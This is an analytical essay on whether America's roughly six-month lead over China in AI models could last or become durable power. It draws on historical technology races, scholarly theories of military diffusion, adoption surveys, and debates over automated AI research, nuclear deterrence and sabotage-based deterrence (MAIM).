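The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by about six months, but we can't tell how long a gap will last from its size. Britain was almost three years ahead of Germany when it introduced a new kind of battleship in 1906, and Germany caught up. The United States was ahead of China in jet engines in the 1980s and still is. How long a lead lasts seems to depend more on what the follower has to copy than on how far ahead the leader starts.

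### Leads that closed

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the American monopoly to last up to twenty years. A month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come much closer in 1944, when they warned the War Department that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

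Groves went wrong mainly by underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. The American and British governments had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, and he was confident that the Soviet Union had very little. But Soviet forces seized about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet authorities then put tens of thousands of people to work digging poorer ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Today's chip controls depend on a similar judgement about a scarce input. That judgement could still be wrong, but the case for it is stronger, because extra labour can make up for poor ore but not for a missing lithography machine.

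Espionage helped the Soviet atomic bomb programme less than people often assume. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it closely. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It still had to build the reactors and plants that made the plutonium.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little power over the Soviet Union. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, when Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and it never used them to stop the Soviet nuclear programme. It may have gained more in its relations with allies. Western European governments felt safer relying on a country that had the bomb, and NATO, founded in April 1949, has lasted decades longer than the monopoly.

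The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, and it seems to have brought the United States no lasting advantage. The United States exploded its first in November 1952, a device of about 80 tonnes that no aircraft could carry. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a design comparable to the American one. A Soviet bomber dropped that bomb six months before an American crew first dropped a hydrogen bomb. Spying helped the Soviet Union little this time, because the early American ideas that Fuchs had passed on did not work.

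HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first ship of the kind, the *Nassau*, followed in October 1909. The new design made older battleships obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world, so Germany could compete in the new type from a nearly equal start. But Britain could hardly have avoided this, because the American and Japanese navies were already planning similar ships.

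Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany after it lost its lead in design. In August 1914 it had 29, counting battlecruisers, to Germany's 17, and the German fleet spent most of the First World War in port. Britain's advantage in numbers came from shipyards and tax revenue that it had before it built the *Dreadnought*.

### Leads that lasted

Early jet engines were easy to copy. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce Nene engines after the Second World War, and by 1950 a Soviet copy was powering MiG-15 fighters over Korea. Later engines run much hotter, with turbine blades that spin in gas above the metal's melting point. Each blade is a single crystal of metal with tiny cooling channels. An engineer who cuts one open can measure its shape and composition, but won't learn how to cast thousands of them without flaws.

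China began work on its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, yet its first stealth fighter, the J-20, still used Russian engines when it entered service in 2017. The security scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a nearly equal engine is not good enough, because even a 0.1% chance of failure is too high in a single-engine fighter. China's commercial engines lag too. Its C919 airliner began passenger flights in 2023 with engines from CFM, an American-French venture.

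The American lead in stealth aircraft began with a Soviet discovery. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a way to calculate how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used it to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983. The United States lost no F-117s in the Gulf War of 1991. Although anyone could read Ufimtsev's theory, no other country had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20, 34 years after the F-117. China now has more than 200 J-20s, so the American lead has narrowed a good deal.

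In chipmaking, the leading group has stayed far ahead of outsiders, but countries within the group have changed places. The Soviet Union copied American chips for decades and fell further behind, because by the time its factories could make a copy, American firms had moved on. Within the leading group, Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips during the 1980s, and Korean firms later overtook the Japanese. Taiwan's TSMC passed Intel, the American leader, in the late 2010s. The United States can still restrict China's supply of chips because factories in allied countries depend on American tools and software. If those allies stopped cooperating, the United States would lose much of that power.

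| Technology | How long the lead lasted | What ended or preserved it | What the leader gained | Did the gain outlast the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Soviet industry, with help from spies, ended it | A stronger position among its allies | Yes, through NATO |
| Hydrogen bomb | 9 months to 3 years | Soviet physicists' own work ended it | Very little | No |
| *Dreadnought* | Almost 3 years | German shipyards ended it | A head start in building the new type | Yes, while Britain could outbuild Germany |
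| Jet engines | About 40 years over China so far | Materials, testing and unwritten know-how preserve it | Better fighters and large airliner sales | The lead continues |
| Stealth aircraft | 34 years | Secrecy, cost and difficult engineering preserved it | Strikes on defended targets with few losses | Partly, in experience and numbers |
| Leading-edge chips | Decades so far | Specialised suppliers, constant improvement and export controls preserve it | Influence over who gets the best chips | The lead continues |

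### Horowitz: money and organisation

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the equipment and the ability to reorganise its armed forces around it. An innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and fits existing habits, but only rich states adopt an expensive one. If an innovation changes what an armed service is for, or threatens the officers who run it, an established power may fail to adopt it and fall behind a newer one.

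Aircraft carriers required both heavy spending and changes in how a navy was organised. Britain invented them in 1918, but its navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships and used carrier planes mainly as spotters for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz's example is a warning to the United States, because the country that invented the carrier fell behind in using it.

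Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Commercial technologies usually spread faster than purely military ones, because companies want to sell them and rivals want to copy them. In the nineteenth century, merchants wanted railways as much as generals did, so no country had a lasting advantage in them. Prussia gained a temporary advantage by working out how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, all of which its neighbours also had. By this reasoning, American AI would reach Chinese firms quickly, and it would matter more which country's armed forces reorganised first. Horowitz was not sure the American forces would. He thought the US military had dropped the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier, partly because of resistance within the services.

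Horowitz also saw that the spread of AI could slow, and the leaders keep their advantage for longer, if training an algorithm required more computing hardware than most countries could afford. He expected a trained system to need much less computing power to run. A single answer still does, but serving millions of users takes enormous computing power, as DeepSeek found with V4 Pro. Hardware therefore protects a lead in AI better than Horowitz expected, though he was writing about systems built for one narrow task.

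The theory's weak point is measurement. Horowitz also tested it on the spread of suicide bombing, using a group's age as a measure of its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, replied that size would be a better measure. Horowitz notes that arguments about military culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

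### Gilli and Gilli: complexity

Scholars have long thought that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what others had to discover. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage has largely disappeared in advanced weapons. Imperial Germany could match Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship, but modern China has struggled to match American fighters.

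Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the complexity of weapons, whose parts can interfere with each other through heat, vibration, weight or radio signals. A weapon with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000. An F-35 has more than 300,000 parts. Most pairs don't interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, usually by testing and failing. What they learn stays in the habits of experienced teams. Writing in War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". They told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that industrial espionage and taking rivals' products apart now yield much less than they used to.

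Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, largely agreed but thought they had left out law and trade. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he observed that governments impose export controls because technical difficulty alone does not keep a technology from spreading. He also pointed to the arms trade, which lets a country acquire weapons it cannot make. China's Russian jet engines and Nvidia chips are examples. A follower that buys from abroad gets the capability at once, but the seller can cut off the supply.

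Complexity protects a lead in chips much more than a lead in models. An EUV machine has the features that Gilli and Gilli describe, and China's lithography project has had the most trouble with parts that depend on long experience, such as the mirrors. A trained model is also complex, but a thief can copy it perfectly without understanding it, which nobody can do with a jet engine. Training methods also involve some unwritten knowledge, but this has not delayed followers for long, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

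### Ding: spreading technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks historians of great powers have paid too much attention to who invents a technology. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that long-run economic leadership goes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as electricity). Spreading it takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular jobs. He thinks these engineers matter more than a few brilliant inventors.

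He tests the idea on three periods:

- **Britain in the first Industrial Revolution.** France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more practical mechanics, who spread iron machinery through many trades.
- **The United States in the late nineteenth century.** Germany led in chemicals. American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to work with them.
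- **Japan in the late twentieth century.** Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did. American firms put computers to wider use, and American universities trained more software engineers.

Each of these cases has rival explanations. Britain had cheap coal and a large empire, and the United States had a huge domestic market. Ding said in a 2025 podcast for the think tank ECIPE that his book was "not claiming to be the end-all be-all" explanation of Britain's rise, only an account of what technology contributed to it.

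In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his evidence to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) used his theory to argue that China was at a disadvantage. Using a 2020 index of national innovation, he separated measures of invention from measures of how well a country spreads technology. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading technology, against 26.9 for the United States. China had only 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding compared China to the Soviet Union, whose scientific and technological strength analysts had overestimated because they looked mainly at its inventions.

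Much of this evidence was already old. The index dated from before ChatGPT, the cloud computing figures came from 2018, and some of the digital access data came from 2017. Ding also testified that China was years, rather than months, behind in language models, but work by DeepSeek and Moonshot has since made that judgement out of date. His argument about adoption could still be right, because a country can build good models and fail to use them.

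### American and Chinese adoption in 2026

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another. More recent figures do not resolve the contradiction.

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI, late 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | Microsoft, in CSIS |
| People who use generative AI, late 2025 | 42.8% of the whole population | 54.6% of working-age adults | China Innovation Watch |
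| Organisations that use generative AI, 2024 | 83% | 65% | SAS and Coleman Parkes, in CSIS |
| Organisations that use AI, 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | McKinsey, in CSIS |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | CSIS |
| Firms' average cloud adoption, 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% | Ding |

Early in the year, The Wire China (2026) reported that AI adoption was still significantly lower in China than in the United States. The size of the gap is very uncertain. Microsoft's estimate implies about 150 million Chinese users, while China Innovation Watch gives 602 million. Microsoft's estimate is based on activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. The 602 million figure includes anyone who had used a generative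 AI product even once in six months.

The two percentages in the second row of the table measure different things, so they don't support China Innovation Watch's conclusion that China is behind. Microsoft's figures imply that China has about 977 million people of working age. If 89% of the 602 million Chinese users were of working age, the share of working-age people using AI would equal the American 54.6%. The Chinese share may well be a little lower, since children and pensioners use AI too. On these numbers the two countries are close, and China's number of users had more than doubled in a year.

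The United States is not among the fastest adopters of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks it 21st in the world, with 31.3% of its working-age population using AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 70.1%. If Ding is right that widespread adoption of new technology makes countries powerful, the United States has not yet repeated with AI what it achieved in the late nineteenth century.

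Use by firms matters more to Ding's theory than use by individuals. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports a KPMG survey that found AI agents in the IT departments of 81% of Chinese firms, against 69% of firms worldwide. These figures don't show how China compares with the United States, and an agent in the IT department may change little in the rest of the firm. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a survey of 205 executives, which found that almost half were getting less from AI than they had expected and many could not work out their returns.

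The two countries also apply AI to different things. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, described by Zhou (2026) in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, found that American developers concentrate more on software, health care, research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers on robots, vehicles, factories and energy. The clearest change from Ding's account is in factory robots. Ding described Chinese businesses as slow to adopt them, but China now has a fivefold lead, though the difference per worker is smaller because China has many more factory workers. Ding had already credited China with success in consumer technology such as mobile payments, and that pattern continues with AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* that executives and investors said China was better at getting AI apps to ordinary users.

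China's weakness in adoption therefore looks smaller than it did in 2023, and in manufacturing it has probably disappeared. The American advantage in cloud computing remains important because most firms use AI through the cloud. Ding's theory is about productivity, which none of these surveys measures, and the technologies he studied took decades to show their full effect. The figures for 2026 do not establish CSET's view that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, though it may be correct.

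### Which cases AI resembles

AI models spread much as the atomic bomb and the early jet engine did. Once the leader has shown that something works, a capable follower can reproduce it, and stolen or published knowledge speeds this up. Advanced chips are more like modern jet engines, where decades of effort and heavy spending have not closed the gap. A late start would set China back months if models were all that mattered, but many years if it also needed to match American chip production.

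How many chips China would need depends on how AI confers power. The Soviet Union did not have to match the American arsenal to deter an attack. If AI has a similar threshold, a fraction of the American compute could be enough. But if power grows with the amount of AI a country can run, the contest is more like the naval race between Britain and Germany, in which the side with more shipyards stayed ahead after both had the dreadnought design. Britain had fewer than two dreadnoughts for each German one, while Nvidia produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

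The *Dreadnought* also suggests how the United States might lose its advantage. If somebody found a way to build excellent models with very little compute, American data centres would lose much of their strategic value, as Britain's old battleships did. China would lose less because it has less compute. This gives Chinese laboratories a particular reason to look for such a method, though an American laboratory could just as easily find it and fail to keep it secret.

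Adopting AI widely is a separate competition from developing frontier models, and it is where AI most resembles Ding's general-purpose technologies. China can reach the frontier late and still be early to use AI in its factories. If Beijing pooled its scarce chips to match an American model, it would give up some of the wider use that Ding thinks makes a country powerful.

### How much six cases can prove

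Six cases cannot support a rule about how long leads last. Even in a random sample of six technologies where three leads had closed, the true share of leads that close could lie anywhere between about 12% and 88%. The six here are famous cases that people usually choose because they already know how each one ended, so they are not a random sample. The two bombs hardly count as separate cases, since the same two countries built them with many of the same people.

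The followers also differed in how hard they tried. The Soviet Union of 1945 gave the bomb priority over almost everything else, while China for many years treated jet engines as one programme among many. Jet engines may have stayed out of China's reach because they are complex, as Gilli and Gilli argue, or partly because China did not try hard enough until recently. China's lithography project is a better test of the complexity argument, because Beijing is clearly trying hard, and the result should be known by about 2030.

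No earlier technology could do much of the research on its own successor. Chipmaking comes closest, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. The leader's profits also pay for the next factory. Those advantages kept the Soviet Union far behind, but they did not stop TSMC from overtaking Intel.

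## Whether a lead of months could become lasting power

If Chinese laboratories reached every new capability six months after American ones, the United States would stay ahead indefinitely. But it would gain lasting power only if it used that lead to do something China could not later match or undo.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one big enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, adopt his definition because they think losing a race for any smaller prize would be much less frightening, since the loser could eventually catch up. A lasting advantage can be far smaller than world domination. The United States might gain one through faster AI research, military superiority, early control of markets and standards, or direct action to stop China's programme.

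### AI that speeds up AI research

AI researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, test it on a small training run, and add whatever works to the next large one. A model that can do part of this work shortens the cycle, and the better model that results shortens it further. Dario Amodei has written that this could let the United States and its allies turn "a temporary lead" over China into "a durable advantage" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). He is right only if AI speeds up research a great deal, the leader gains more from this than the follower, and the leader can turn better models into power before the follower has them too.

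A shortage of chips limits how much research can speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, make progress only about 25 times faster.

Even so, a short lag in time could then mean a very large gap in progress. In six months, a leader moving at three times the ordinary speed would make 1.5 years of ordinary progress, and at 25 times it would make 12.5 years. For comparison, 12.5 years ago was mid-2014, three years before Google described the transformer.

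The lag in calendar time need not grow. If a Chinese laboratory starts to accelerate six months after an American one, and accelerates just as much, it will reach every later stage six months late. The lag grows only if the Chinese laboratory speeds up less. Suppose the American laboratory works at 25 times the ordinary speed, but a lack of chips limits the Chinese one to 10 times. The American laboratory makes 25 years of ordinary progress in one year. The Chinese laboratory starts half a year later and needs two and a half years to make the same progress, so it finishes two years behind.

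| American speed | Chinese speed, starting six months later | American lead in ordinary progress when China starts | Calendar lag once both have made 25 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 25 times | 25 times | 12.5 years | 6 months |
| 25 times | 10 times | 12.5 years | 2 years |

American secrecy could also slow China. If American companies kept their automated researchers to themselves, Chinese laboratories could neither distil them nor use them for their own work. China's lag would shrink if spies stole one of these systems, or if the leader ran into a problem that more research could not quickly solve.

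American laboratories have published a good deal of evidence about how far this has gone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

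Claude does best when people have already defined the task. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also had Claude agents study how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results.

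OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday by a human. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

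It is hard to infer the overall speed of AI progress from these figures. METR (2026) distinguishes the time that AI saves from the value it adds, because people often use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Epoch AI studied 41 engineers working on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if Anthropic's code is as good as before, the eightfold increase in it means the company's researchers have more than doubled their total output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

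Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that speeding up the staff's work 40 times would far more than double the pace. If the relation between workforce and speed in the AI Futures Project's model also holds on a smaller scale, 40 times as many researchers would make progress more than five times faster, and four times as many would make it almost twice as fast.

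Both estimates imply AI had less than doubled the pace of progress by the spring of 2026. A six-month lag therefore amounted to less than a year of ordinary progress, far less than 12.5 years. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thinks AI is making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in ability that came with Mythos.

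The feedback loop also would not by itself exclude China, because a Chinese laboratory that built an automated researcher would get the same kind of help later. For the American lead to last, China would have to remain short of chips, or the United States would have to use its better models to preserve the lead in some other way.

### Military superiority

Better models would matter most if they let the United States disarm China. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and billions of tiny drones to disable them. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks he could be right but is unsure. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discuss three ways AI might end deterrence: by destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, by disabling the networks that command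 them, or by stopping its missiles in flight. If the United States could do any of these things, it might need only a few months' lead, because it could then dictate terms to China and stop it from ever rebuilding its arsenal.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks China could prevent all three. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea's population is 7% the size of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the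 outcome.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at about the same moment. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, so a president could not know how likely it was to work, even with help from a very intelligent AI.

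The defender could also make the task harder by building decoys, hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could put its missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where American vessels could not hunt them. Missile defences would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course at random. Even perfect missile defences would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat, and governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling.

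Hendrycks and Khoja reply that speed matters more than any single weapon. A country with vastly better AI could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Timing is the weakest part of Fearon's case, because submarines and decoys take years to build, but the attacker has to build things too. Fearon expects long delays between an AI's idea for a weapon and a force that can use it, since factories and armed services must both adapt. Six months of research at 25 times the ordinary speed might yield 12.5 years' worth of designs, but factory construction would not keep pace. A lead of months therefore favours the defender, except in cyberattacks, which need no factories.

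Rendall and colleagues object that humans may be no more able to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

Smaller military gains are more plausible. Fearon concedes that AI could help a country take territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An AI that secured one side's networks while disabling the other's could help greatly in a conventional war, at least for a while. A country can keep the territory it wins even after the loser acquires the same technology. But on Fearon's argument, no such gain would let the United States overrule China on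 anything China would risk nuclear war over.

### Markets and standards

If American companies offer the best AI first, foreign customers may build their businesses around it and find switching expensive. The revenue would then pay for the next generation of models, and other countries might write their technical standards to suit American products. China could later match the technology but find that customers were already committed to American suppliers.

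JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) judges that the United States still has a meaningful overall lead, but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. Chinese companies offer cheap models that are good enough for many jobs, and they sell complete systems across the developing world. This gives China influence over standards and how other countries handle data.

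Open-weight models are the main obstacle to an American lock-in. A customer who has downloaded a Chinese model can run it without paying its developer or fearing that the developer will cut off access. American companies can still charge more for difficult work that only their models can do, but they will struggle to keep customers with simpler needs. The same freedom also makes it hard for Chinese developers to keep their customers.

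Data centres and chips lock customers in for longer than models do, because they are expensive and stay in use for years. The United States has the advantage here, since Huawei cannot meet demand inside China and so has few AI chips to export. A developing country might well run a Chinese model on American hardware.

A head start could also leave the United States permanently richer. If AI raised American growth from 2% to 10% for one year, and China then had the same AI and both countries again grew at equal rates, the American economy would remain about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. Two years of 30% growth would leave it 62% larger. Growth like this has not begun, and JPMorganChase finds that the productivity gains needed to justify the investment in AI have not yet appeared across the whole economy. Fearon would add that wealth gives a country little power to coerce an opponent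 with nuclear weapons.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that early gains will last. He argues that long-run success depends on the benefit a country gets from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that was slower to reach advanced AI could later overtake the leader if it coped better when systems failed.

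### Stopping China from catching up

The surest way for a country to keep its lead is to stop its rival from catching up. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, complains that people who want to race to AGI rarely say whether they would do this, or why a real government would do it rather than settle for something easier. He does not accept that the winner could ask its AIs for ideas, because a cleverer adviser will not help if the country's leaders are unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

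Gwern's test case is the four-year American atomic monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb. Gwern calls this a workable plan for keeping nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. In 1946 Washington instead proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but it would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and continued its programme.

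Advocates of chip controls have an answer to Gwern. Washington already slows China by denying it chips and the machines that make them, which requires neither bombs nor AGI. It could tighten the controls while it was ahead and use the extra time to tighten them again. The United States had no equivalent during its atomic monopoly, because the Soviet Union could find its own uranium. But chip controls only delay China, and if it makes enough advanced chips of its own in the 2030s, their advocates will need another answer to Gwern.

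AI might also make sabotage more tempting than bombing was in 1948. A cyberattack on a training run kills nobody, and the attacker can deny it, so an American president might approve one even though Truman would not approve a war. The attacks would have to succeed repeatedly, though, since China could repair the damage and start again.

Gwern also asks who "you" refers to in the claim that "you" would win the race. Private companies build the American models, so the country's lead belongs to several competing firms. None of them can impose terms on China, and a president who wanted to use their AI to do so would first need their cooperation or control over them.

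### What China could do while behind

A country that expects to lose power for good has a reason to act before that happens. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on Fearon's 1995 theory of war. Two countries can usually find a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting. The bargain may fail if one of them is about to become much stronger, because that country cannot credibly promise to honour it afterwards. A United States with superintelligence could break any assurance it had given while weaker.

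This would push China towards war only if its leaders expected something close to ruin, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as the Communist Party losing power entirely or China ceasing to be a great power. Leaders who see AI as something like electricity would expect neither, and would have no reason to risk war.

In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests that China might not want to interfere with American AI. It could let the Americans reach AGI first and expect to make better use of it than they would. It would then want to steal American research, not destroy it. Theft would also become more rewarding as AI took over more of the research. A stolen model that could do research would give the thief much of the workforce for building the next one, though the thief would still need chips.

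Sabotage would make sense for China if it could not keep up even by stealing. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Small attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. But they tend to do less damage, and the American AI industry is so large that a few of them would not cripple it.

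Open attacks on American data centres are much less likely, because the United States would know who launched them and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yet governments sometimes take terrible risks when the alternative looks worse. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Rendall and colleagues mention the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington risked nuclear war to stop a shift in the balance of power.

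China could put pressure on the United States over Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made. A blockade or war that closed the factories there would leave the United States with the chips it already had, but would remove most of its advantage in new ones. China would lose an enormous amount of trade and perhaps lives, but this is one of the few ways it could narrow the gap in chips without making more of them. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

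Negotiation would be the least burdensome option for China, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in limits on the leader. But it would be hard to check that both sides were complying. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House book, thinks inspectors could keep track of chips, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for. He suggests that each country account for most of its computing power, so that the rest would be too little to matter. The US government would still have to decide that such a deal was worth more than its lead.

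Mueller says the leader can discourage an attack by protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival that it has little to fear. These approaches conflict, because forces that can retaliate also look threatening, and a country that makes itself vulnerable to reassure its rival gives up some protection. He therefore favours measures that make nobody else less safe, such as spare capacity and better methods for tracing cyberattacks.

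### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The United States and China would watch each other's largest AI projects and threaten to disable any that came close to giving its owner such dominance. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and perhaps missile strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be a huge number of AIs designing their own successors without human help. If MAIM worked, neither country could turn faster AI research into dominance.

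Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threats credible. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a hostile state could interrupt the supply of AI chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would stop anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

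Detection may be a bigger problem. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that deterrence of this kind needs a stage of AI development that rivals can recognise and interrupt in time. He warns that the final acceleration might take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts it takes months or years.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, adds that spies who count chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm, as many in Washington did before DeepSeek released R1. They can also mistake a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. A country that missed a rival's breakthrough could be left at that rival's mercy, and a false alarm could start a war. If each side feared that the other was about to attack, both would feel pressure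 to strike first.

The evidence from OpenAI suggests that the trigger would be hard to pinpoint. Its agents already do three times as many workdays as its staff, but people still choose the problems and often step in. If human involvement shrinks gradually, research without humans will have no clear start date. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report publicly how far they have automated their research. Such reports would help rivals judge the danger, provided the rivals believed them.

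In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether there would be anything to deter, because they doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AIs took over the research could suddenly leap ahead. Which view is right depends on how fast automated research would be and whether the follower could soon do it too. A gap of a few months would be worth fearing if research ran at 25 times its ordinary speed, but not at the speeds seen in 2026.

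Other RAND researchers prefer to make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to build an AI industry that can survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if each country's data centres stay vulnerable to attack by the other.

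### A lead as time for safety work

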